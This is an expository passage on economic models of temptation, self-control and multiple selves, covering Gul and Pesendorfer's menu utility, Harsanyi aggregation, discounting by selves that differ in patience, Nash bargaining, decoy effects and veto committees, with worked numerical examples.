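The model that Gul and Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 doesn't need a second self at all. They assign a value to each menu A, meaning a set of options from which the person will choose later:

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here x and y can each be any option on the menu. The number u measures how good an option is when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose a salad has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while a burger has a u of 4 and a v of 5.

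| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of menu | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 0 | 10 | Salad |
| Salad and burger | 10 | 5 | 5 | Salad |
| Burger only | 9 | 5 | 4 | Burger |

She would give up as much as 5 units to remove the burger from the full menu. If it stays, she still eats the salad, because the salad's total of 10 is higher than the burger's 9, but resisting the burger loses her those 5 units. If the burger's v were 7, its total would be 11 and she would eat it. The full menu would then be worth 4 to her, the same as a menu with only the burger.

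Someone who pays to remove a burger from her lunch menu can't be maximizing a single utility function over food alone, but she could be maximizing one over menus. She is worse off eating a salad when a burger is available than eating the same salad when it isn't, and she holds this preference both in the morning and at lunch. One fixed utility function can therefore produce both temptation and a demand for commitment, so paying to remove an option is weaker evidence of competing interests than it first appears.

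This formula rules out some behaviour, even though freely redefining the outcomes might seem to make any behaviour fit. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that it applies exactly when a person's preferences over menus meet four conditions. Three extend the usual conditions of expected utility theory. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that two menus combined be no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse one. Someone who can control themselves around cake or crisps alone, but not when both are available, may violate it.

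To explain preference reversals, Gul and Pesendorfer later extended the model to an indefinite series of choices. If only immediate rewards are tempting, a person's choices can reverse without any change in her underlying preferences.

Strotz thought there was no clear answer to whether removing a temptation makes a person better off. He compared her successive selves to brothers who take turns controlling an estate, so that one brother's gain may be another's loss. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person has a single self, and removing the temptation makes her better off. But if she always gives in to temptation, the two models imply the same behaviour, so her choices alone can't show whether she has two selves or one.

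### When self-control gets harder

In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, a temptation that the person resists makes her worse off but never changes which of the other options she picks. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that her choice is unaffected, because they think each extra bit of self-control lowers her utility more than the last. For example, if choosing an option lowered her utility by the square of the gap between its temptation value, v, and the highest v on the menu, adding a temptation she resists could change her choice among the other options.

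| | u | v | Net value without ice cream | Net value with ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Frozen yogurt | 7 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Ice cream | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |

A person picks broccoli over yogurt, but picks yogurt as a compromise when ice cream is also available. If the strain of resisting were proportional to the gap in temptation between her choice and the most tempting option, rather than to the square of that gap, she would pick broccoli both times. The strain of resisting an added option can therefore change her choice even if she doesn't pick that option, as can a lost excuse or a changed bargain between internal interests.

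She also stops behaving like an expected utility maximizer. Suppose fruit has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and cake has a u of 6 and a v of 3. If she is certain to get what she picks, fruit is worth 10 − 9, or 1, and cake is worth 6, so she picks cake. If she has only a one-in-three chance of getting what she picks, the expected gap in temptation falls to 1. Fruit is then worth 3.3 − 1, or 2.3, and cake is worth 2, so she picks fruit. A unified maximizer would not switch, because a lower chance of getting either dessert reduces the value of both in proportion. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, show that a theory with such rising costs can keep set betweenness but has to give up this proportionality.

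Fudenberg and Levine's main evidence is an experiment that Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin published in 1999. People memorised a number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on their way to another room. When the real desserts were on the table, 63 percent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering two. When the table held only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

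This suggests that resisting a vivid temptation uses some of the same capacity as remembering digits. In the experiments on hypocrisy, a similar task seemed to leave people with less attention for making excuses. If people chose cake only because they made excuses for it, remembering the longer number should have helped them resist. Restraint therefore probably takes attention too.

The dessert experiment fits a cost of self-control that rises ever more steeply, but Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that a proportional cost, with a higher rate for people who are remembering more digits, would fit equally well. They prefer the steepening cost partly because other studies found that people had less self-control after exercising it. Ainslie replies that merely expecting an unpleasant task has the same effect, so people can't literally be running out of something.

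### Who wants to be bound

John points out in *When Commitment Fails* that models of temptation and dual selves also predict a demand for commitment, so finding such a demand does little to show which model is right. Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't commit themselves more often. He answered that they are unsure what they will want or be able to do later, so they also value keeping their options open.

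Assets that are hard to sell may be useless as a form of commitment. Laibson's work suggested that present-biased people would put their money into them, but Peter Maxted showed in 2024 that these assets don't restrain someone who can still draw on other savings or borrow. Present bias therefore need not make people want them.

Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, paid employees of a large company to use its gym. The payments worked well while they lasted, but had modest long-run effects at best. The researchers also let some employees stake their own money on continuing, and the improvement lasted longer in that group.

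Many people in the gym study by Carrera and colleagues signed contracts to exercise less as well as contracts to exercise more. The contracts to exercise more did increase exercise. But information that made people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced their demand for contracts, whereas the models imply that sophisticated people should want commitment more than naive ones. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off on the whole, and that paying people for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

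John argues that offering commitment helps people who fully understand their self-control problem but may harm those who understand it only partly, because they might choose a penalty too small to change their behaviour and then pay it. This may have happened to some of the Philippine smokers who lost the money they had put into the no-smoking account.

### Resisting temptation in full view

Ainslie's main objection is that these models don't explain how someone can deliberately consider a temptation and still refuse it. In the game between successive selves, a person can only make arrangements in advance. In the other models, he argues, a special source of motivation suppresses the impulse, and its strength doesn't come from the rewards at stake. He asks what stops Fudenberg and Levine's short-run self from choosing its own preferences.

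This is a little unfair to Gul and Pesendorfer, because the woman in their model does compare the salad with the burger while both are available. But they take u and v as given, so their model doesn't explain why her health still counts for so much when she is hungry and the burger is in front of her. Ainslie's explanation is that she expects this lunch to set a precedent for many others.

He also objects to equating the effort of resisting a temptation with the temptation's value, because smokers who always abstain on the Sabbath report little effort. An economist could reply that cigarettes tempt them less on that day, but would then need to explain why.

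Economists prefer their models partly because the models make definite predictions. Fudenberg and Levine accept that a model with several solutions may suit some situations, but they prefer one with a single solution if it fits the facts equally well. Ainslie admits that his theory can't predict a person's choice from her incentives, and suspects that no theory can. He compares her to a water molecule in a river, whose path is chaotic even though the river flows reliably downhill.

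Fudenberg and Levine's model implies that if a chore always takes the same effort and has no deadline, a person will do it immediately or never. Some early readers objected that people often delay for a while and then act. Fudenberg and Levine replied that the effort usually varies from day to day, so the test is whether it varies enough to explain how long people wait. They knew of no experiment that had measured this.

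## When several selves add up to one utility function

A person with several selves can still maximize a single utility function, depending on how the selves' preferences combine. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns those preferences into one choice or ranking, and economists have worked out which rules produce a single utility function. Combining preferences this way is fairly easy when the selves differ only in what they want, but much harder when they also disagree about what will happen or how much the future matters.

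### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups of people that applies equally well to selves. Suppose that each self maximizes expected utility, and that the person as a whole does too. Suppose also that the Pareto condition holds, so that the person prefers an option whenever every self prefers it, and is indifferent whenever every self is. Then, as Pitis (2023) sets out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, the person's utility must be a weighted sum of the selves' utilities, plus a constant:

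V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

The weights are the same in every choice. A coalition that meets these conditions is therefore also a unified maximizer.

The proof relies on how expected utility treats lotteries. For each self and for the person as a whole, the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of the outcomes' utilities. The Pareto condition also requires two options to be equally good for the person if each self expects the same utility from both. Only a weighted sum of the selves' utilities meets both requirements.

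Another rule is to value each outcome at the highest score any drive gives it. An agent that follows this rule has a utility function, but it sometimes chooses one option when all its drives prefer another. The hungry, frightened rat from the discussion of action selection is an example, if its drives' scores are treated as utilities. Running to the dish is worth 10 to hunger and 0 to fear, hiding in the corner is worth 0 to hunger and 8 to fear, and searching along the wall is worth 6 to hunger and 7 to fear. Under this rule, the dish is worth 10, the corner 8 and the wall 7. A coin toss between the dish and the corner is then worth 9, so the rat prefers the toss to the wall. But the toss is worth only 5 to hunger and 4 to fear, so both drives prefer the wall. If the rat adds the scores instead, the toss is worth 9 and the wall 13, so the rat prefers the wall too.

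Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the person as a whole obeys the axioms of expected utility, but a coalition of selves may not. Three selves that settle everything by majority vote satisfy the Pareto condition, yet their joint preferences can be circular, like the stamp collector's. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Doubling all of one self's utilities and halving its weight changes none of the person's choices, so saying that hunger has twice the weight of fear means little unless we have some other way to compare the two.

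Real minds probably meet Harsanyi's conditions only roughly, but weaker versions of his result still hold. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows violations of the Pareto condition up to a fixed size and proves that the whole's utility then differs from a weighted sum by at most half that size. Selves may also be unable to rank some options. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, show that the whole's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums rather than a single one. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, describe each such self by a set of utility functions and use a version of the Pareto condition that still applies when some selves reserve judgment. They prove that if one function is chosen from each self's set, some weighted sum of the chosen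 functions is a utility function of the whole.

### Selves with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem requires all the selves to agree on probabilities. Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that, under some further conditions, different people's probabilities cannot be combined into a single set that represents them all (recounted in Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice*, 2011).

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use an example to show where the difficulty comes from. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 27 units. Both prefer this bet to cutting the cake in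 half, which gives each of them 20. But a robot that maximizes the sum of their utilities will cut the cake, because that produces 40 units and the bet produces 30, whatever the colour. Critch and Russell prove that a robot with any fixed weights, equal or unequal, does worse than the bet for at least one of them.

The robot can carry out the bet if its weights change with what it sees. It starts with equal weights and multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice all of it is now worth 27 and cutting it is worth 20, so she gets the cake. In effect, the robot acts as if it didn't know whose beliefs were right and cared about each person only if that person's beliefs were right. When people share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule is the same as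 Harsanyi's formula.

Similar disagreements could arise within one person. The car seller in the discussion of self-deception might have one part that believes the car is sound and another that knows about the fault. Both parts might welcome a bet on the brakes, each expecting to win. They would agree to the bet only because they disagree about the facts, and at least one of them is wrong, so it isn't obvious that the seller should respect their agreement. Pitis points out that such a bet turns out badly overall if whoever carries it out knows more than the parties do, and recommends bringing their probabilities into line first. Two parts of one brain can often do this by sharing evidence. Modules that can't share evidence would keep their separate beliefs, so the obstacle to a single utility function would remain.

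A stricter Pareto condition makes the obstacle larger. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers members who may each hold a range of probabilities. It adds to the Pareto condition the requirement that the whole never rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does too. Under both requirements, the whole can take everyone's preferences into account only if all members share one exact set of probabilities.

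### Selves with different patience

Selves can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how long to wait. Jackson and Yariv describe a couple who share everything they consume and always choose whatever gives them the most total utility. Their example applies equally to two selves in one person. One self has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.8. Both discount exponentially, so neither ever reverses its preferences.

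A person with an impatient self and a patient self can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow. Each day of delay reduces a reward's value by half for the impatient self and by a fifth for the patient one. The 10 units today are worth 10 to each self, or 20 in total. The 15 tomorrow are worth 7.5 to the impatient self and 12 to the patient one, or 19.5 in total, so the person takes the 10. If both rewards come a day later, the 10 units are worth 5 and 8, or 13 in total, and the 15 are worth 3.75 and 9.6, or 13.35, so she plans to wait for the 15. But if she adds up the selves' utilities in the same way tomorrow, she will take the 10.

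This happens because the impatient self loses interest in distant rewards much faster than the patient one, which leaves the patient self with more influence over choices about them. Averaged over the two selves, the first day's wait removes 35 percent of a reward's value, the second removes about 32 percent of what is left, and the third about 28 percent. Over long delays, the daily loss approaches 20 percent, the patient self's own rate. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of the utilities of selves with different discount factors produces this kind of present bias, as long as the selves get the same pleasure from each day's consumption.

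Other mixtures of selves produce familiar discount curves. If many selves have discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average discount curve is exactly 1/(1 + D), where D is the delay in days. This is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1, which Sozou derived from uncertainty about risk. Combining a self that cares only about today with one patient self gives Laibson's beta-delta formula, where β is the patient self's share of the total weight. For the same reason, researchers who fit a single curve to the choices of many people may find a present bias that no individual has.

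The person might try to avoid present bias by combining the selves in another way, such as by using a discount factor halfway between theirs. In the table, one self has a discount factor of 0 and cares only about the first day, one has a factor of 1 and cares about all three days equally, and one has a factor of 0.5.

| Plan | Units on days 1, 2 and 3 | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
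|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Uneven | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose the person has only the two extreme selves and uses the factor of 0.5 as a compromise. Both selves prefer the uneven plan to the steady one, because it has more on the first day and more in total. The compromise ranks the steady plan higher, which violates the Pareto condition.

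Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem is general. They call a rule time-consistent if its ranking of two plans never changes when both are postponed by the same amount, and never depends on days when the plans are identical. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had shown in 1960 that, for smooth enough preferences, a time-consistent whole must use a single constant discount factor. If none of the selves has that factor, they will all prefer some plan that the whole rejects. If one of them does, the whole has to adopt that self's preferences and ignore every self with a different factor. Therefore, no rule can satisfy the Pareto condition, be time-consistent, and take into account selves with different discount factors.

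Jackson and Yariv call a rule that follows one self "dictatorial", which may sound worse than it is. Pakhnin (2021) points out in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that always following the self with the median discount factor would count as dictatorial, even though a different self could become the median if the selves' patience changed.

Voting among the three selves in the table doesn't help either, because the results form a cycle. The uneven plan beats the steady one with the votes of the two extreme selves, the early plan beats the uneven one with the votes of the impatient and middle selves, and the steady plan beats the early one with the votes of the middle and patient selves. The two extreme selves can always outvote the middle one by backing a plan that moves consumption from the middle of the period to both ends. Pakhnin notes that the middle self does win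 if the selves may vote only on the plans that each of them likes best, but this result depends on excluding every other compromise.

### Keeping a plan by shifting the weights

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a person with several selves can be time-consistent in the ordinary sense of sticking to her plans. They separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

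- *Stationarity* concerns choices made on a single day. If on Monday she prefers 10 units that day to 15 on Tuesday, then on Monday she must also prefer 10 units on Thursday to 15 on Friday.
- *Time invariance* requires the same attitude on different days. If on Monday she prefers 10 units at once to 15 a day later, she must prefer this on Tuesday too.
- *Time consistency* requires her to keep to her plans. If on Monday she plans to give up 10 units on Tuesday for 15 on Wednesday, she must still want to do so on Tuesday.

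Halevy showed that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A sum of the utilities of selves with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it can be time-invariant or time-consistent but not both. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance. If a person gives up time invariance, she can take every self into account and still keep her plans.

To do this, she multiplies each self's weight by its discount factor every day, then rescales the weights to add up to one. In the example with factors of 0.5 and 0.8, equal weights become 0.5/1.3 and 0.8/1.3 after a day, which gives the patient self about 62 percent. Waiting for 15 units is now worth about 10.3 on average, more than the 10 she could have at once, so she waits as she had planned. After five days the patient self has about 91 percent. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá,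 2016) derives the same rule for a group that shares its consumption efficiently, and notes that every weight except the most patient member's eventually shrinks toward zero.

On Monday the impatient self valued Saturday's pleasures at about 3 percent of Monday's, and the person still counts them at that rate when Saturday comes. This applies the impatient self's own discount and isn't a punishment. She behaves as if she had fixed the weights once and were maximizing the total utility her selves assigned to the whole plan on the first day. She therefore maximizes a single utility function, but that function depends on the date she started.

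Pitis gives an example in which these shifting weights prevent procrastination. A person can work or play each day. Playing is worth 0.5 to a playful self with a discount factor of 0.5, and working is worth 0.3 to an industrious self with a factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.0 and working forever is worth 3.0. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.2, compared with 3.18 for playing two days first. If she weighs the selves equally every day, she makes the same plan every morning and plays forever, the worst of these outcomes. If she shifts the weights to 0.5 and 0.9 after the first day, working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so she works. To shift the weights, she has to remember that she has already had her day off, and one number for each self is enough to record this.

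It is less clear that a person should honour weights she set long ago. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at sixty. Ada spends most of hers within ten years while Bertha saves. An adviser with time-invariant preferences would then give some of Bertha's money to Ada to make them equal again. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. Millner and Heal think time invariance is more realistic when different people make the decision at different times, as when each generation of a country's citizens decides how much oil to extract.

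A mind could resemble either case. If the impatient self lasts for years and keeps track of what it has had, it is like Ada. But a craving doesn't usually weaken because the smoker indulged it last week, and an appetite that returns at full strength each evening acts more like a new generation with no memory of the old agreement. The person would then need something to hold her to her original weights. Ainslie's personal rules might do so if she expects that resetting the weights once will lead her to reset them every day.

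The best evidence for shifting weights comes from households. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study by Abi Adams and colleagues, who strongly rejected the idea that couples spend money as if they had one constant discount factor. The researchers found considerable support for a model in which each partner's weight changes as time consistency requires. Partners can remember who spent what and complain about it, so this doesn't show that weights shift the same way among the parts of one mind.

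As a compromise, Pitis suggests letting the original agreement fade gradually, so that a person mostly keeps her plans but today's preferences don't bind her forever. Pakhnin describes another compromise, proposed by Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke, which weakens the Pareto condition so that it applies only when all present and future selves agree. In the table, both extreme selves prefer the uneven plan on the first day. But on the second day the impatient self would rather have 10 units than 4, so the agreement is no longer unanimous and the person may keep to the steady plan. With this weaker condition, she can give every self some weight and still use a single constant discount factor, provided the selves differ only in patience and she is more patient than the least patient of them.

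### How many selves behaviour can reveal

If selves can combine in so many ways, some set of selves might explain almost any behaviour. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) suppose that a person has several orderings of the options, and that each choice is the best available according to at least one of them. They then look for the smallest number of orderings that explains all the person's choices.

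A diner orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. No single ranking of the dishes explains both choices, but two rankings do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may still have no inner conflict, and may just take frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak.

With N options, N − 1 orderings are always enough. Let b be the option the person chooses when everything is available. For each other option, write an ordering that puts it first and b second. If the person picks anything other than b, the ordering with that option on top explains the choice. If she picks b from a smaller menu, some option must be missing, and the ordering that starts with the missing option explains the choice. Nine orderings can therefore account for any pattern of choices among ten dishes. Kalai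 and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options grows, nearly all possible patterns need N − 1 orderings. An explanation with two selves is therefore quite informative when there are many options, while one with nearly as many selves as options explains nothing.

But the smallest number of orderings needed to explain someone's choices can be a poor guide to how they make them. The polite guest who always takes the second most comfortable chair has one simple habit, yet explaining it takes three orderings if there are eight chairs and six if there are 64. A voter who always picks the candidate in the middle of the political range would need more than 9,400 orderings if there were 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed considerations, balanced against each other in every choice, explain him better. Their method can't represent this balancing because it explains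 each choice by a single ordering, which leaves no room for compromise.

Allowing selves to compromise creates a different problem, since the resulting theory may be untestable. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study models in which several utility functions jointly determine each choice, in a way that can depend on the menu. They find that even a theory that fully specifies how the selves combine typically has no testable implications unless it also limits the number of selves. They measure irrationality by counting violations of the principle that removing an option the person wouldn't have chosen should leave her choice unchanged. The more violations, the more selves it may take to explain them. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), shows that if rescaling all the utilities doesn't affect the choice, five selves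 per violation are nearly always enough.

A weighted sum with fixed weights is easier to refute, because it never lets the availability of a third option change the ranking of two others. If the salad has a higher total than the burger, it still does when the soup runs out. Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation is also testable, because it has only two functions, which must combine in one particular way.

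Discount curves show how much the number of selves matters. If a person has just two selves, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, each extra day of waiting should eventually remove 20 percent of a reward's remaining value. On Ainslie's hyperbolic curve, the percentage lost each day keeps shrinking toward zero. Experimenters could tell these apart with long enough delays. But if the theorist may add any number of selves, their average can match a hyperbola exactly, and no choice between delayed rewards will show whether the person has a single hyperbolic curve or many selves who each discount consistently.

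Researchers therefore need evidence about the selves that is independent of the choices they want to explain. The work on hungry and thirsty mice is a good model, because the experimenters could identify the neurons behind one drive and stimulate them separately. If a theorist says in advance that a mouse has a hunger self and a thirst self, and that salty food will strengthen only the thirst self, the claim can easily turn out to be wrong.

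### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested whether people become inconsistent when they combine other people's preferences. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), sixty people at a laboratory in Los Angeles acted as planners, each making 38 choices between ways of paying a group of three others. The experimenters gave the group members different discount factors. Jackson and Yariv report that three quarters of their participants showed a present bias and less than two percent were time-consistent.

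In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second had one of 0.9. The planner chose between 105 units in the first period and 160 in the second, then between the same amounts, each paid one period later. The third member got 80 units whatever the planner chose.

| Option | First member | Second member | Total for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 210 |
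| 160 in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| 105 in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 116 |
| 160 in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 136 |

A planner who maximizes the total takes the earlier payment in the first choice and the later one in the second. More than a third of the planners showed this present bias. Random choices would almost never produce so many present-biased planners. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total. The rest also tried to avoid unequal payments, though most gave this fairly little weight.

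The experiment involved no real delays. The members' discount factors were exchange rates that made units from later periods worth less money, and the planners' choices affected other people's earnings rather than their own. This was deliberate, since real delays would have mixed the planners' own impatience with the effect of combining preferences. The results show that someone can produce a present bias just by trying to satisfy several people who differ in patience, but not that an impatient person has several competing interests in his head. A planner reads the members' payoffs off a screen and adds them up. Whether the brain does anything similar with its own subsystems is a question for the imaging studies, which mostly found a single shared signal of value.

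Millner and Heal add that the experiment tested only stationarity, because the planners never had to revisit a choice. To test time consistency, the experimenters would have to let a planner choose a plan for several periods, pay the group for the first period, and then ask her to choose again from what was left. A planner who had shifted her weights toward the patient members would keep to her plan, while one who went back to her original weights might well abandon it.

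## Bargaining coalitions that have no single utility function

A mind that adds up its selves' utilities with fixed weights maximizes a single utility function. If the selves instead bargain over each choice, the mind may not maximize one, because the bargain can depend on options they don't choose and on what happens if they fail to agree.

### Nash's solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what two bargainers should agree on. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. A party's gain from an option is its utility from that option minus its utility at the disagreement point. Among the options that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, the Nash solution is the one with the largest product of gains. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule doesn't require comparing one party's utilities with the other's. Doubling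 all of one party's utilities doubles every product, so the same option still has the largest one.

Suppose a woman has one self that wants fun and another that wants to finish her novel. If they can't agree, she spends the evening dithering on the sofa, which is worth 0 to both.

| Option | Gain to fun-loving self | Gain to writing self | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: stay at a party all evening | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
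| Q: write all evening | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R: leave the party early and write while tired | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Flip a coin between P and Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Nash's rule ranks R above both P and Q, but ranks a coin flip between P and Q above R. No expected-utility maximizer ranks options this way. The coin flip's expected utility is halfway between those of P and Q, so if R is better than both, it is also better than the flip. A weighted sum would never pick R. If the weights add up to one, R is always worth 0.4, while the better of P and Q is worth at least 0.5.

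The coin flip is also hard to stick to. If the coin picks the party, the writing self gets nothing, and R is again better than P under Nash's rule. The selves will therefore want to renegotiate, and if they expect this, they may as well settle for R from the start.

The disagreement point can affect the choice too. Suppose the woman has two plans for the weekend. One is mostly writing, worth 4 to the fun-loving self and 8 to the writing self. The other is mostly seeing friends, worth 6 and 5. With the sofa worth 0 to both selves, the products are 32 and 30, so she mostly writes. Then a new television series makes the sofa worth 3 to the fun-loving self. The products become 1 × 8 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 15, so she mostly sees friends, although neither plan includes the series. A weighted sum would rank the two plans as before.

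### How a third option can change a bargain

Adding a losing option doesn't change the Nash solution if the disagreement point stays the same, because every other option keeps the same Nash product. Real choices often do change when such an option is added. *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) proposes a different kind of bargain to explain two of these changes.

Suppose someone is choosing between flat A, which has better schools nearby, and flat B, which has a shorter journey to work. One self cares only about schools and the other only about the journey. Each self gives a flat one point for every available flat it ranks lower. The person compares the lower of each flat's two scores and takes the flat where it is highest. A and B both have a lower score of 0, so they tie. The table shows the scores when a third flat, C, comes on the market.

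| Flat C | Ranking by schools | Ranking by journey | A's scores | B's scores | C's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than B in both ways, but with a shorter journey than A | A, B, C | B, C, A | 2 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Shortest journey and worst schools | A, B, C | C, B, A | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |

B wins in both cases because its lower score is 1 and the others' is 0. The first case shows the attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes people favour the one that is clearly better than it. The second shows the compromise effect, in which an extreme option makes people favour the one in the middle. A unified maximizer who was indifferent between A and B would remain indifferent. If the selves added their scores, they would still pick B in the first case, but all three flats would tie in the second.

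The two effects give the theory little independent support, because de Clippel and Eliaz derived their rule from conditions that include both. The experimental results are also mixed. In 2014, Shane Frederick and colleagues reported that the attraction effect disappeared when products were shown as pictures rather than described with numbers. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (2025), Hasan, Liu and colleagues tested six products, such as laptops and paper towels, in 24 display formats. They found a significant effect in 23 formats, and on average people chose the favoured product about 1.5 times as often as its rival. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers.

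The decoy effect seems to be much smaller in shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, compared pairs of popular wines across 3.6 million purchases from a British grocery chain. When one wine of a pair was cheaper and better rated than the average alternative, preference shifted toward it by roughly one percent. They had to infer which wines were on the shelf from what other customers bought that day.

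The compromise effect may be weaker when people spend real money. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 effects of this kind and judged the attraction and compromise effects the best supported. But two of the three studies that compared real with hypothetical purchases found a weaker compromise effect when people paid. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers, found that adding a third option reliably changes the balance between the original two but only weakly raises the favoured option's share of all choices.

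Bargaining can produce both effects. In *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021) observed them when people negotiated with each other, although the appeal of equal payoffs limited them. But simpler processes may be enough to produce the effects. Hasan and colleagues note that honeybees and even slime moulds show the attraction effect, and a slime mould is unlikely to have selves that negotiate. In one leading model, people pay more attention to differences between similar options, so B's advantage over C counts for more.

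People may also abandon the choice when they have time to think. In *Fast Then Slow*, Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) let participants revise hurried choices between options with an objectively measurable value. The attraction effect grew in the first seconds and then largely faded, except when the options were equally good. This looks more like a quick shortcut than a settlement between selves, although selves would have little to bargain over in a task with a correct answer.

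### Committees whose members have vetoes

Selves could also make a change only when all of them accept it. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines a committee of two ordering pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and the committee changes its order only if neither objects. It will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. But it won't switch from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to pepperoni.

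The committee has incomplete preferences, meaning it doesn't rank some pairs of options. This differs from indifference. An indifferent agent with a pepperoni pizza would switch to mushroom to get a free drink, but the committee's pepperoni lover would still refuse. If the committee gave equal utility to options it can't rank, a mushroom pizza with a drink and one without would both have the same utility as pepperoni, and therefore the same utility as each other, even though both members prefer to have the drink.

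Nobody can lead such a committee around a losing cycle like the stamp collector's. It accepts a swap only if no member is left worse off, so it can't end up with its original pizza and less money. A committee that decides by majority can, because each vote can make one member worse off.

A veto committee's final choice depends on where it starts and what it is offered first. If a committee with a cheese pizza is offered pepperoni, it will accept, and then refuse mushroom. If it is offered mushroom first, it will end up with mushroom. Wentworth thinks markets work similarly. Traders accept only deals that don't harm them, so the outcome depends on how wealth was distributed at the start.

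Wentworth argues that if an agent's preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycles, some committee with vetoes would make the same choices. The choices therefore don't prove that a committee exists. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) points out that preferences can also be incomplete because a person thinks several conflicting utility functions are reasonable.

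Wentworth suggests that people usually behave roughly like such committees. This could explain why someone stays in a mediocre job when every alternative is worse in some way. But it doesn't explain the smoker who throws away his cigarettes every night and buys more every morning. He loses money each time he repeats the cycle, and a committee with stable members would have vetoed one of the two steps.

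### Contracts across decisions

A common argument for expected-utility maximization is that an agent that doesn't maximize wastes resources or can be exploited by others. A veto committee can't be exploited in the way the stamp collector was, but it can miss opportunities that would benefit all its members. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that these missed opportunities give the members a reason to become a single maximizer, though Wentworth had earlier seen nothing wrong with remaining a committee.

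Suppose a man has one self that loves the sea and another that cares about his career. Moving to the coast would be worth +10 to the first and −1 to the second. A promotion with longer hours would be worth −1 to the first and +10 to the second. If each self vetoes whatever harms it, he neither moves nor takes the promotion. But if the selves can make a contract covering both decisions, they will agree to both changes and gain 9 each. An agent that maximized a weighted sum of the two selves' utilities would choose both changes without a contract, as long as each self had more than one eleventh of the total weight.

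Wentworth and Lorell's own example is harder because the two sides may not get equal opportunities. Two people share a pizza, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One likes anchovy best, and the other likes it least. The anchovy hater vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the anchovy lover vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both could gain by giving up these vetoes, because they could then trade mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni. But if they get many more chances to give up anchovy than to acquire it, the deal would leave the anchovy lover worse off.

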